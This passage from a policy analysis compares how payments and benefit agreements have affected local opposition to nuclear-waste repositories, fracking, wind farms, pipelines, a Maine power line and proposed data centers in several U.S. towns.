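The act turned this into a sequence of steps. A developer gives notice that it wants to build, and the host town forms a local assessment committee to negotiate with it. State grants let the committee hire its own technical advisers. The two sides then work out a siting agreement, a binding contract that can cover both payments and how the plant will operate. Neighboring towns can also petition for compensation. If the talks reach an impasse, the matter goes to arbitration. The *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act* still contains all these steps, and lawmakers have removed only one section, in 1996.

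The law's record is very poor. Developers proposed several plants during its first decade, and not one of them was built.

The arbitration clause may be part of the reason, because it let a town negotiate the terms but gave it no secure right to refuse the plant. Any agreement was a defeat for a town that didn't want the plant on any terms, so it made sense for the town to delay and use the state's grants to find faults in the proposal. Under the procedure, money also came up while residents were still asking whether the plant would poison them. Demand for new treatment plants may have been weak as well, since companies were learning to produce less waste and could send the rest to other states. But the law was supposed to produce agreements with towns, and it failed to do that before weak demand could matter much.

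A community benefits agreement for a data center resembles a Massachusetts siting agreement in content, but a town council with zoning power can usually refuse the data center agreement. That ought to make honest bargaining more likely.

### From Buan to Gyeongju

South Korea tried both ways within about two years. Its government had been looking for a nuclear-waste site since the 1980s and had given up on several after protests. In July 2003 the head of Buan, a west-coast county, volunteered the island of Wido without his county council's agreement. The government promised large sums for regional development, but the cabinet ruled out the cash payments to each household that many islanders also expected.

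Buan's residents protested for months, sometimes violently. In February 2004 they organized their own vote, and about 92% of those who voted opposed the repository. The state didn't recognize the result, but it abandoned the site.

For the next attempt, the government changed the plan as well as the payment. It separated low- and intermediate-level waste from spent reactor fuel, which is far more dangerous, and a special law of March 2005 barred any spent-fuel facility from the community that took the less dangerous waste. The law also fixed the host's reward in advance: 300 billion won (about $290 million at the time), fees for the waste it received, and the headquarters of the state's nuclear power company. No place could be chosen without a local referendum.

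Four cities and counties entered, and on November 2, 2005 all of them voted in favor. Gyeongju, a city in the southeast, won the repository with the highest yes vote, 89.5%. The main payment, roughly $1,000 per resident, went into public funds rather than to residents as checks. The repository opened in 2015.

Gyeongju is the best counterexample to the idea that offering money destroys consent. It doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because Buan had also received a generous offer. Unlike Buan, Gyeongju had a vote before the decision and a credible limit on what would be buried there. Competition also helped, because a city that voted no would see the money go to a rival, which makes a reward look less like a bribe and more like a prize. Gyeongju already had a nuclear power plant, so it was also used to the industry.

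Opponents also disputed how the cities reached their majorities, complaining that local officials had campaigned for a yes and that a suspiciously large share of the votes were absentee ballots. Ulsan, the large city just to the south, had no vote. If the Korean rules had given the wider region a say, as Nidwalden's did, the outcome might well have been different.

### The form and timing of the offer

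Offering money could reduce Swiss villagers' willingness to host nuclear waste, but Nevadans were much less willing to begin with. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 residents of the state, where the federal government wanted to bury spent fuel under Yucca Mountain, and 1,201 people in the rest of the country. They offered the Nevadans annual rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 for 20 years, or up to $100,000 in total. None of these sums reduced opposition significantly.

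Offering payment in Nevada therefore didn't increase support for the repository, but it didn't reduce it either. Residents' views depended on how serious they thought the risk was, above all to future generations, and how far they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people have to be convinced a repository is safe before compensation can have much effect. They proposed strict federal standards and local control over how the site runs. Putting safety first makes sense if people treat it as a condition for accepting the site and not as something to trade for money. Payment can then make up for the remaining annoyance, but only once people believe the site is safe.

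Later research mostly agrees. Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther reported in 2001 that benefits did more to win acceptance for an ordinary landfill or a prison than for a nuclear repository. A data center is closer to the landfill, because its noise and water use are easier to measure and limit than the risk from waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. The crowding-out argument is also weaker for data centers. Someone has to store a country's nuclear waste, and half of Wolfenschiessen seems to have felt a duty to do so. Few Americans feel a duty to host a data center, and three-quarters of them opposed one nearby in Heatmap's survey, so there is little civic goodwill for a payment to undermine. A payment may still anger undecided people.

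The form of the payment also matters. In 2002 the economist Carol Mansfield and her colleagues found that people tended to prefer public goods to money as compensation for a public harm. A park or a clinic also stays in the community when households move away. In *Exchange Relationships and the Environment*, Claro tried to explain the preference with a study of a landfill in Santiago, Chile. He distinguishes three kinds of social relationship, based on care, justice and freedom, each with its own rules about what people may exchange. Cash belongs to the market, where everyone is free to buy and sell. If residents see the landfill as a question of justice between neighborhoods, cash is the wrong kind of exchange, and they may reject any amount of it but accept something of equal value in another form.

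On this view, the form compensation takes can decide the result, as it may have done with the tax rebate in the University of Virginia survey. But not every public project will work. A developer who offers a town a playground in exchange for its vote is still trading a benefit for a vote, and wind-farm developers have been suspected of doing this too.

Switzerland has since changed its approach by choosing a site before discussing money. Nagra chose its present site at Stadel, north of Zurich, on geological grounds in 2022. Swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*, a page from the plant operators' association, calls the payments voluntary and a recognition of the region's contribution to a task for the whole of society. This presents the money as thanks for doing a duty, whereas the survey question in Wolfenschiessen seemed to offer people a price for it. The operators expect to pay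 about 800 million francs, according to The Swiss Times' *The most important questions and answers on the nuclear waste repository*, which adds that property experts expected home values to fall by up to 10% in the long run.

Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* and press reports describe a survey by the research institute gfs.bern, which found that 68% of people in the region would accept the repository, compared with 66% nationally. The result calls for some caution because Nagra paid for the survey and wants to build the repository. The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024) reports that 71% approve of compensation for the region as long as it isn't "excessive", which suggests that a bigger offer could still do harm.

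People around Stadel also have less say than voters in Nidwalden had. After the dispute over the Wellenberg site, Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 removed the cantons' power to veto a repository. Stadel and its canton can negotiate over the money, but the only vote that could now stop the project is a national referendum.

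## Payments for shale gas, wind farms, pipelines and power lines

Surveys and votes show what people think of a payment around the time of the offer. Energy companies have been paying their projects' neighbors for much longer than data center developers have, so their record shows what opponents did in the years after an offer.

| Project | Who received money | Who could stop it | What happened to the opposition |
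|---|---|---|---|
| Shale gas in Lancashire, England | Nearby households and local groups | National government | It continued until the government halted fracking |
| Shale gas in Pennsylvania | Landowners, counties and municipalities | State government, and municipalities to a limited extent | It won some restrictions, but drilling went on |
| Wind farms in Denmark | Neighbors, local investors and municipalities | Municipal councils | It organized nationally |
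| Coastal GasLink pipeline, Canada | Elected First Nations councils | Governments and courts | Courts and police overrode it |
| New England Clean Energy Connect power line, Maine | Electricity customers, host counties and energy programs | State regulators and, in principle, voters | It won a referendum and lost in court |

### Small checks in Lancashire

In 2015 Lancashire County Council refused to let the gas company Cuadrilla drill at Preston New Road, near Blackpool. The national government overruled the council in October 2016, so residents had lost their local veto before Cuadrilla began paying them.

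Ministers had meanwhile proposed a Shale Wealth Fund. It would have given host communities up to 10% of the tax revenue from shale gas, perhaps £1 billion over 25 years, according to the UK Government's *Local people a step closer to unlocking up to a billion*. According to edie's *New shale consultation deepens fracking controversy*, each site could bring its community up to £10 million and each household up to £10,000, but nobody would be paid until a well produced gas, at least five years after exploration began. No site reached production, so the fund never paid out.

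The government hoped the money would make fracking more popular. In its April 2016 survey, 19% of the public supported fracking and 31% opposed it, according to The Conversation's *Government will need to do more than share shale gas profits*. By March 2019, support had fallen to 12% and opposition had risen to 40%. Most of these people didn't live near a proposed well and couldn't expect a payment, so the figures don't show how the offer affected people who could.

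The industry also had a voluntary scheme, a charter described in the Scottish Government's *Unconventional oil and gas consultation* (2017). Companies promised one-off payments for exploratory sites and at least 1% of revenue once they were producing gas. Cuadrilla paid about £240,000 under its scheme. DrillOrDrop's *Questions over local benefit from Cuadrilla's fracking fund* (2022) reports that a charity gave nearly £97,000 of this to four organizations, none of which could say how many people had benefited. More than half of the £97,000 went to a broadband company, but another provider upgraded much of the area the company had planned to serve. A church had not yet spent its £12,000.

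For the site's second well, Cuadrilla asked residents how to use £100,000. It reported that 79% of participants wanted the money to go directly to households, but only 250 of the 741 eligible households took part, according to DrillOrDrop (2017), so those in favor made up little more than a quarter of eligible households. The 29 households within a kilometer of the site qualified for £2,070 each, and another 259 within 1.5 kilometers qualified for £150 each. These payments took distance into account, unlike NorthPoint's equal checks in Hazle, but a house just outside the inner circle got about a fourteenth as much as one just inside it.

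Cuadrilla (2018) called it encouraging that 85% of those entitled to the money had applied. Susan Holliday, who lived near the site and belonged to the Preston New Road Action Group, did not consider this evidence of consent. She told DrillOrDrop that people short of money may take a payment for something they object to, or take it because they expect the project to go ahead anyway. Holliday was an active opponent, but her argument is reasonable and also applies to the checks in Hazle.

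Cuadrilla started fracking in October 2018. In August 2019 it caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and people reported damage to buildings across the Fylde region, far beyond the 1.5-kilometer circle. The government imposed a moratorium in England that November, shortly before a general election, after the industry's regulator said it couldn't reliably predict such tremors.

Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the fracking moratorium in September 2022 and promised to require local consent. Ministers reportedly favored offering £1,000 per household, which would have cost about £288,000 around Preston New Road. They never decided how close a household had to be to count as local. Truss resigned in October, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days. Labour then won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised to ban fracking permanently.

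Cuadrilla's payments didn't end the opposition, but they were too small to show what £10,000 per household would have done. They also didn't address the earthquakes, which were the government's stated reason for stopping fracking.

### Pennsylvania's royalties and impact fee

In Britain the state owns the gas under people's land. In Pennsylvania it belongs to whoever holds the mineral rights, often the landowner, and state law guarantees the owner a royalty of at least one-eighth. This can give a Pennsylvania farmer a financial reason to support a well that he might have fought in Lancashire. However, some families sold their mineral rights generations ago, and neighbors who don't own any get the truck traffic but no royalties.

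Local governments get money from a separate impact fee, which Pennsylvania has charged on shale wells since 2012. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Announces $243.8 Million in Natural Gas Impact Fees for Pennsylvania Communities* (2026) reports that $133.8 million of the fee for 2025 went to counties and municipalities affected by drilling. Most of the rest went to environmental and infrastructure projects across the state. The fee has raised more than $3.12 billion in total.

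Lycoming County and its municipalities received almost $11 million for 2025, according to the Sun-Gazette's *Lycoming County brings in nearly $11M from 2025 impact fees* (2026). The money goes into public budgets and amounts to roughly $95 for each of the county's about 114,000 residents. The amount depends on the gas price and the number of new wells, which rose from 309 in 2024 to 444 in 2025. A county that has built the fee into its budget therefore has reason to welcome more drilling long after the original approval.

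The 2012 law also required municipalities to allow drilling in almost every zoning district, and those that refused could lose their fee money. Several municipalities sued, and in December 2013 the state's Supreme Court struck down the zoning requirement but left the fee in place. Some local governments clearly cared enough about controlling where companies drilled to risk losing the money.

Royalties alone don't explain the contrast between Pennsylvania and England, because they can create strong local support for drilling without deciding what a state government does. Landowners in neighboring New York stood to earn royalties from the same shale, and many campaigned for permission to lease, but the state banned fracking in 2014. Opponents also won in part of Pennsylvania in 2021, when the interstate commission that manages the Delaware River banned fracking throughout the river's basin.

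### Whether wind payments cause acceptance

Wind farms pay people in more varied ways. A landowner can lease ground for a turbine, a neighbor can get compensation for living beside it, and a community can receive a yearly grant or own a share. In its guidance, the Scottish government asks developers to give communities £5,000 a year per installed megawatt, so a 50-megawatt wind farm would pay £250,000 a year.

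For *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019), Ben Hoen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 people who lived within five miles of large American wind turbines. Of these, 8% had a negative view of their local project, but the share was about a quarter among those within half a mile. People who had received compensation tended to be more positive.

*Landowner Attitudes toward Natural Gas and Wind Farm Development in Northern Pennsylvania* (Jeffrey Jacquet, 2012) found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,028 landowners in an area with both industries. Those with energy leases or development on their own land generally viewed the industries more favorably, while living near development on someone else's land made little difference.

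Neither survey shows that the money changed anyone's mind. Landowners who dislike turbines are less likely to sign a lease, so the people who get paid include many who already approved. Most projects also have to overcome local opposition before they are built, so the surveys may leave out the places that fought hardest. People who hate the turbines may also have moved away. Any of these would make payment and acceptance correlate even if payment had no effect.

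Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik, in *Local Acceptance of Renewable Energy* (2011), compared two German towns in Saxony. In Zschadraß the community owned part of the local wind project, while in nearby Nossen a commercial company owned the turbines. Residents of Zschadraß were more positive about wind power. Owning a share could have made them so, but a town that was already enthusiastic would also have been more likely to buy one. Surveying the same residents before and after the purchase would have helped to separate these explanations.

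From 2009, Denmark required wind developers to compensate homeowners if turbines reduced a property's value by more than 1%. Developers also had to offer at least 20% of a project's shares to local people, with priority for those living within 4.5 kilometers. Another scheme gave the municipality 88,000 kroner per megawatt (about $16,000 at the time) for projects such as parks and cultural activities.

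In the same year, opponents founded a national association of turbine neighbors that fought projects around the country. *Distributive Fairness and Local Acceptance of Wind Turbines* (2020), by Marie Leer Jørgensen, Helle Tegner Anker and Jesper Lassen, examined three Danish projects and found that the schemes did little to increase acceptance and that some residents saw them as bribes. To buy shares, a neighbor needed savings and had to be willing to risk them on a project she might dislike. The payment for lost property value could also confirm her fear that the turbines would make her house harder to sell.

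Three projects can't show what would have happened without the law, and opposition might have been worse. But Parliament accepted that the shares weren't working well. In 2020 it replaced them with a yearly tax-free payment to close neighbors, who no longer have to invest anything, and gave the nearest homeowners the right to sell their houses to the developer. A Danish municipal council can still refuse to zone land for turbines, though, and neighbors who are paid can still lobby it.

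### Two authorities on one pipeline route

Coastal GasLink is a 670-kilometer pipeline that carries gas across northern British Columbia to an export terminal at Kitimat. By September 2018 its developer, now called TC Energy, had signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route. The company offered payments, jobs and training, and said it would award about C$620 million in contracts to Indigenous businesses. Several council leaders publicly defended the pipeline as a way out of poverty.

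But Canada's Indian Act created the elected councils mainly to govern reserves, which are small parts of the land First Nations traditionally used. The Wet'suwet'en also have hereditary chiefs, who claim authority over some 22,000 square kilometers outside the reserves. These chiefs opposed the route and had been among the plaintiffs in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1997 that Indigenous title to land could still exist in the province. The court ordered a new trial on whether the Wet'suwet'en held such title, but it never took place, so nobody had settled who could agree to a pipeline on behalf of the Wet'suwet'en.

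The dispute also divided the Wet'suwet'en. Three women with hereditary titles formed a group, funded by the company and the province, to explore an agreement, and lost their titles as a result.

Opponents blocked access to the route, and the company obtained court injunctions against them. Police enforced the injunctions with arrests in January 2019, February 2020 and November 2021. The 2020 arrests set off sympathy blockades on railways across Canada, and the Canadian National Railway temporarily shut down its eastern network. The federal and provincial governments then agreed to negotiate with the hereditary chiefs about title, but did not agree to stop the pipeline.

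In 2022 TC Energy offered the First Nations along the route an option to buy 10% of the pipeline, and groups representing 16 of the 20 signed up. The offer gave communities that already supported the project a larger stake, but it did not address the chiefs' claim that the company needed their permission. TC Energy finished laying pipe in late 2023, and the terminal shipped its first cargo in mid-2025. Prosecutions of people who had blocked construction continued after the pipe was laid.

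The project's estimated cost rose from C$6.2 billion to C$14.5 billion. The blockades, the pandemic, difficult terrain and disputes with contractors all contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Opponents made the project harder to build, but they couldn't stop it while the courts and both governments treated the elected councils' agreements and the official permits as sufficient.

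### Maine's vote against a power line

The New England Clean Energy Connect carries hydroelectric power from Québec through Maine to customers in Massachusetts. Central Maine Power, the state's largest electric utility, proposed it in 2017. The 145-mile direct-current line needed a new corridor through 53 miles of commercial forest, which gave Mainers reason to ask how they would benefit.

The utility first offered about $22 million to communities along the route, besides the construction jobs and tax revenue. It then offered $50 million to programs in Massachusetts before offering anything to Maine's ratepayers, which angered Barry Hobbins, the official who represents them, according to the Bangor Daily News' *State regulators endorse key permit for CMP's $1 billion hydropower project* (2019). Hobbins and a lawyer for industrial electricity users started negotiations that raised the package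 to $258 million, the Sun Journal reports.

Central Maine Power (2019) set out the terms in a filing with state regulators. The largest part was $140 million to reduce its customers' electricity rates, followed by $50 million for low-income customers. The terms also included money for heat pumps, electric-car chargers and rural broadband. Franklin County, on the route, would get a $5 million development fund.

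The company would pay most of these totals over 40 years. Averaged over that period, the $140 million comes to $3.5 million a year, or about $5.50 a year for each of roughly 640,000 customers. Nearly all the payments would start only when the line began operating, as NorthPoint's would when its first building opens.

The package did win over organized groups. The signers listed in the utility's filing include the state chamber of commerce, an electricians' union and two environmental groups, the Conservation Law Foundation and the Acadia Center. The two environmental groups also got a say in how to spend some of the electric-car money. Deborah Donovan of the Acadia Center told Canary Media that the deal was a chance to make progress on issues where the utility had previously stood in the way (*Maine transmission settlement could spur clean energy investments in state*).

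Other environmentalists rejected the agreement. The Natural Resources Council of Maine (2019) told the regulators that it was against the public interest and that its signatories didn't represent a broad enough range of interests. Some towns on the route also opposed it, as did the energy companies NextEra, Calpine and Vistra. These companies owned power plants that would have to compete with cheap hydropower, and a heat-pump fund wouldn't compensate them for lost sales.

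The regulators approved the line and the package in May 2019. They didn't need every party's agreement because their rules required only that the signatories represent a reasonably broad spectrum of interests. In 2020, Governor Janet Mills, who supported the deal, negotiated another $40 million for ratepayers from Hydro-Québec, the power supplier. Opponents were already trying to put the project to a statewide vote. Maine's highest court rejected their first attempt as unconstitutional, so they wrote a new proposal and collected signatures again.

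On November 2, 2021, 59% of Maine voters approved a ban on such lines in the region the corridor would cross. The ban won in every county except Aroostook, according to Bangor Daily News' *See how every Maine town voted in the CMP corridor referendum* (2021). Franklin County voted to block the line despite its development fund. Aroostook, in the far north, wasn't due a share of the $140 million because it buys its electricity from a different utility.

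The line's supporters had heavily outspent its opponents. Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1's support and opposition campaigns raised $99.6 million* puts their fundraising at $72 million, almost all from the utility's corporate group and Hydro-Québec. Opponents raised about $28 million, most of it from the rival energy companies. That money makes it hard to treat the result purely as residents' verdict on the package. Central Maine Power was also very unpopular after years of complaints about its bills and service, and some people probably voted against the company more than the line, though $5.50 a year gave them little reason to support the line anyway.

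### How construction defeated the referendum

The developer sued the next day. It had already spent nearly $450 million, 43% of the expected cost, and had cleared about 124 miles of the direct-current corridor. It argued that voters couldn't take away a permit it had relied on to build.

Chief Justice Stanfill (2022), in *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands*, explained when Maine's constitution protects a developer from a later change in the law. The developer's permit must be final, with no appeals left, and the new law must remove or severely limit the right the permit gave. The developer must also have spent substantial sums in good faith before the law changed, without speeding up the work just to create a legal claim. A developer that meets these conditions has a "vested right" that the new law can't cancel retroactively, however good the reasons for that law.

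The timing of the work was therefore crucial. Crews started clearing land on January 18, 2021, four days after the federal government issued the last project-wide permit. Opponents were collecting signatures for the referendum at the time. The state's lawyers argued that a company that knew about the petition couldn't have been building in good faith. The court disagreed, reasoning that a developer with a valid permit doesn't have to wait in case voters change the law.

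The court left the facts to a trial. In April 2023 the jury found 9–0 that the developer had done enough work in good faith, according to Associated Press' *Developers have right to finish transmission line to Mass., Maine jury says* (2023). Work resumed that summer. Stanfill's opinion notes that courts in Maine and other states already applied a similar rule to ordinary building permits. Opponents of a data center may therefore also lose the chance to stop it by referendum once construction is well under way.

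The line began commercial operation on January 16, 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations* (2026). It opened about three years late, and its cost rose from roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

The concessions package won lasting support from the organizations that could negotiate and sign the 2019 agreement, but it couldn't commit the voters. The chamber of commerce, the electricians' union and the industrial electricity users joined the lawsuit on the developer's side, while the Natural Resources Council of Maine joined on the other. When the power started flowing, the Conservation Law Foundation and the Acadia Center both praised the project in the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Welcomes Completion of New England Clean Energy Connect Project*. Those two groups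 may have supported it mainly for its climate benefits, but the concessions had given them a reason to sign.

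## Deals offered to local governments in Lancaster, Olyphant, Delhi Township and Tucson

After Central Maine Power reached a deal with organized groups, it lost a vote among people who had no way to sign one. Data center developers run the same risk when they bargain with a council or county board.

| Place | Main concessions | Could the public body refuse the project? | What it did | Latest position |
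|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million, limits on water and noise | Probably not | Signed an agreement in late 2025 | Residents still objected in December 2025 |
| Olyphant, Pennsylvania | $101 million | The developer disputed this in court | Settled, 5–2, in November 2026 | The project needs final land development approval |
| Delhi Township, Michigan | $20 million, besides taxes | Yes | Refused, 6–0 | The developer had not applied for rezoning |
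| Tucson, Arizona | Recycled water for cooling, replenishment of water used | It could refuse only annexation and city water | Refused unanimously in August 2025 | Construction is under way outside the city |
| Stokes County, North Carolina | Money for emergency services and legal fees, besides taxes | Yes | Approved the project, backed out, then signed a 15-year agreement | A lawsuit over the rezoning is pending |

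### Who signs and who doesn't

A community benefits agreement binds only the people and organizations that sign it. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* distinguishes private agreements, which a developer signs with a coalition of residents' groups, unions and environmental organizations, from public ones, which the developer signs with a local government. Private agreements are still rare for data centers.

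A coalition that signs a community benefits agreement has to give something in return, which can be support for the project or a promise not to sue, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026). In Nashville in 2018, the coalition Stand Up Nashville agreed to support rezoning for an unpopular soccer stadium in exchange for commitments on wages, affordable housing and child care. The mayor eventually supported the stadium largely because of that deal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

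A private agreement can therefore win over organized opponents, though probably not all of them. The Federation, a policy research group, advises coalitions to leave out people who will never accept the project and those who would support it without a deal. This makes negotiation easier, but it leaves the people most likely to keep fighting outside the agreement.

All five offers in the table went to public bodies. In a public agreement, the municipality gets the money and officials provide the votes and permits. Residents promise nothing, so they can still sue, campaign or vote the officials out. A developer can therefore buy a council's support without winning over the residents at the hearing. This need not be corrupt, since the money goes into public funds and officials may sincerely think they got a good price.

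### Lancaster's contract

The World Resources Institute believes Lancaster's agreement was the first public one for a data center. Chirisa Technology Parks plans three buildings on two campuses in the city, one of them at a former printing plant. The first tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. It intends to invest $6 billion in a site that would start at 100 megawatts and could reach 300, according to CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave to Deploy $6B for Pennsylvania Data Center*. City officials negotiated directly with Chirisa, and the council scheduled its vote on the agreement for November 20, 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025).

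The November draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) runs for 20 years. The developer would pay $10 million into an economic development fund and $10 million into a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. Most of the money depends on progress at the two buildings on the eastern campus. Each fund would get $2.5 million when a building's construction financing arrives and another $2.5 million within 30 days of that building starting operations. Only $250,000 would be due soon after signing, to plan how to spend the development fund.

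Lancaster's agreement sets fairly strict limits on water use and noise. Each campus can use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day, while the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. At nearby homes, noise from the site can't exceed the level of the quietest hour measured before construction, with separate limits for day and night.

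The promise of 100% clean electricity is weaker. The owners can meet it by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States, and a ten-year contract satisfies the requirement for the full 20 years. An owner on the eastern campus can also drop to 80% clean power by making one payment of $2.5 million. If a 100 MW building ran at full power for ten years, the missing 20% would be about 1.75 million megawatt-hours. The payment would equal roughly $1.43 per megawatt-hour, so it would save the owner money whenever the premium for clean power was higher than that.

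The developer must secure the payments with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the city or the foundation that holds the development fund if the developer doesn't. One covers the $20 million, although the city can accept a guarantee from a wealthy company instead, and another covers $10 million in possible clean-energy payments. The signers are limited liability companies set up to own the properties, and the World Resources Institute warns that a community can end up with a worthless contract if such a company dissolves or goes bankrupt. It recommends that the parent company sign too. Lancaster's letters of credit largely protect the payments from this risk, but they don't cover the commitments on noise or water.

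If a campus is too loud, the city must notify the owner and allow at least 30 days for repairs before asking a court for an order. The city believes a court could, in the worst case, shut the site down. But the city can demand a noise check in response to complaints only once every two years, and residents can't enforce the contract themselves.

Apart from the planning money, an owner owes nothing until it has a construction loan and all its final permits, with no appeals pending. A resident who appeals a permit would therefore also delay the city's payments, which gives the city a financial reason to want the appeal to fail.

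The World Resources Institute calls the agreement's limits on water, energy and noise a good model. It is more critical of how such deals are made, and cites a complaint by the local group Lancaster Stands Up that the city excluded the public and hid the details until the last minute. The Institute also recommends independent monitors and fixed daily penalties for violations, neither of which is in Lancaster's draft.

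The Federation of American Scientists adds that the agreement has no numerical hiring targets, independent community board or air monitoring, and blames these gaps on timing. The city's zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that the existing rules allowed data centers on both sites, and demolition started before the city had a deal. But the Federation's memo also uses Lancaster as an example of what a city can win before "key approvals are locked in", which is hard to reconcile with its criticism of the timing.

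The city also promised to exempt the project from the data center zoning rules it was preparing. Mayor Danene Sorace said there was no room in Lancaster for any other data centers, so the new rules may never apply to one. The main exception is the western campus, which will be subject to the rules if Chirisa doesn't submit plans within two years.

Because the city probably couldn't have refused the project, it is fair to compare the deal with what the city would have got from the old zoning alone, and by that standard it did well. But the deal didn't end residents' opposition. The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025) appeared less than four weeks after the scheduled vote. Some of the concerns it reports are about higher electricity bills and coal plants staying open longer, which a contract with one city can do little about.

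### Olyphant settles a lawsuit

In Olyphant, a borough of a little over 5,000 people in northeastern Pennsylvania, the developer combined its offer with a lawsuit. ERCOR Triboro wants to build seven data centers, each with 96 MW of computing capacity, on 470 acres. A previous owner received approval for warehouses there in 2022. The borough required a conditional-use hearing, where a developer's experts testify about whether a project meets the zoning rules and residents can question them.

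ERCOR sued in June 2026 to avoid the hearing. It argued that the zoning ordinance didn't mention data centers when the borough approved the warehouses, and that a data center was similar enough to the uses the district already allowed by right. If the court agreed, it could order the borough to issue the zoning permit. ERCOR's lawyer also represents data center developers in several other townships in the region.

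In November the company offered to settle and to pay the borough $101 million, or more than $18,000 per resident. Five of the seven council members voted for both, even though one resident after another had asked them to refuse, according to WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*. The council gave no explanation at the meeting. Its solicitor, John Brazil, said the settlement would make ERCOR comply with the borough's conditions and avoid "potentially losing in court where there would be no restrictions".

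A council in this position can reasonably accept money that it thinks is too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members expect the data centers to do $150 million of harm with the borough's conditions and $180 million without them. If they were free to refuse, they should do so, because $101 million doesn't cover the harm. But if they fight the lawsuit and lose, the borough suffers $180 million of harm and gets none of the money. A settlement would leave it only $49 million worse off ($150 million minus $101 million). Settling is therefore better on average if the chance of losing is above 27% (49 divided by 180), and legal costs would lower that threshold.

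So the vote isn't good evidence that the council thought $101 million was enough. A resident, Nicole Pasko, reminded members that most of them had earlier said they personally didn't want data centers in town. They could have held that view and still voted as they did if they thought one was coming anyway.

It's unclear how strong ERCOR's case was. A judge in neighboring Luzerne County had ruled against NorthPoint even though Hazle Township's ordinance didn't mention data centers either. But ERCOR could also rely on the warehouse approval. The size of its offer suggests that the company wasn't certain of winning, or that waiting for a ruling would have been expensive.

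About three-quarters of the money would come in 15 yearly payments of $5 million, starting after the borough issues a permit for the site's electrical substation. Most of the rest also depends on permits and openings, so the borough will lose money if it delays them. The deal includes $20.5 million for community investment, but the payments it lists, $2.75 million for each of seven buildings, total $19.25 million.

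The Mid Valley School District, whose campus is 1.5 miles from the site, gets nothing under the agreement. Residents worried about how to evacuate the schools in a fire, and the developer has promised to keep talking to the district. People also objected to the 400 diesel backup generators, which wouldn't meet the strictest emission standard. Without the conditional-use hearing, they can no longer cross-examine ERCOR's experts on these issues, but they can still comment when the planning commission considers final land development approval.

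The deal satisfied a majority of the council but seems to have made the opponents angrier. Mary Chichura, one of the speakers, said, "This is a council benefits agreement, and not a community benefits agreement." Another resident, Natalia Berjashi, was collecting signatures demanding that some council members resign, and said opponents would keep coming to meetings. Bill Gaughan, a county commissioner who opposes data centers, also predicted that the fight would continue.

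ERCOR expects to build the substation and first building by 2028. Elsewhere in Pennsylvania, a smaller sum was enough to win approval. Despite public opposition, Middlesex Township's supervisors voted 2–0 in September 2026 for a data center project in a 16-building complex, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). Under the township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), the developer would pay $14 million for purposes such as land preservation, public safety, parks and property tax relief.

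### Delhi Township refuses in three days

Delhi Township, near Lansing, Michigan, risked much less by refusing a data center. Lighthouse Sustainability, a Colorado developer, wanted to explore a campus of up to one gigawatt on 423 acres there that could cost more than $10 billion. The zoning didn't allow industry on the land, and the township had a 12-month moratorium on data centers through April, so Lighthouse, unlike ERCOR, couldn't plausibly claim a right to build.

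The developer proposed a $20 million community benefits agreement, worth less than five months of the $53 million a year it projected in local taxes. Homeowners who took part in a related program would get rooftop solar panels and batteries that the developers said could halve their electricity bills. Lighthouse planned weekly meetings and a residents' advisory committee, and promised to drop the project if the community didn't support it.

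Three days after the announcement, the township board voted 6–0 to oppose the project, the radio station WOWO reports. The supervisor, Eddie Montemayor, accused Lighthouse of harassing residents with phone calls and misleading mailers. Most speakers at the packed meeting opposed the project, citing noise, the view from a lakeside park and the broader consequences of AI. The $20 million and the solar panels would not address those broader consequences.

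The board refused too quickly for this to be a good test of what a better offer could have done. Nobody had negotiated, and some residents asked the board to wait for a formal proposal. They also doubted that the first objectors spoke for the whole township. The board controlled the zoning, so it could have listened to the developer for months and still said no. Its choice not to do so suggests the members saw little political reward in looking open to a deal.

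The resolution doesn't permanently protect the land from development. Lighthouse had not submitted an application for the board to deny. The regional economic development agency, which had announced the project with Lighthouse, still has an option to buy the property and is preparing it for industrial use with a $6.5 million state grant.

### Project Blue leaves the city

Tucson's council also rejected the deal it was offered, but the developer found another way to build. Beale Infrastructure, which is also building near De Soto, proposed Project Blue for a 290-acre site beside the Pima County Fairgrounds, just outside Tucson. It wanted the city to annex the land and supply water. The city would eventually have supplied treated wastewater for cooling, which city officials said would avoid using groundwater. Beale also promised to replenish the water the project consumed.

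Replenishing water means paying for projects that return or save as much water as a site uses. A company might store water underground, fix leaking pipes or pay farmers to irrigate less. Microsoft has made a similar promise for its data centers nationwide.

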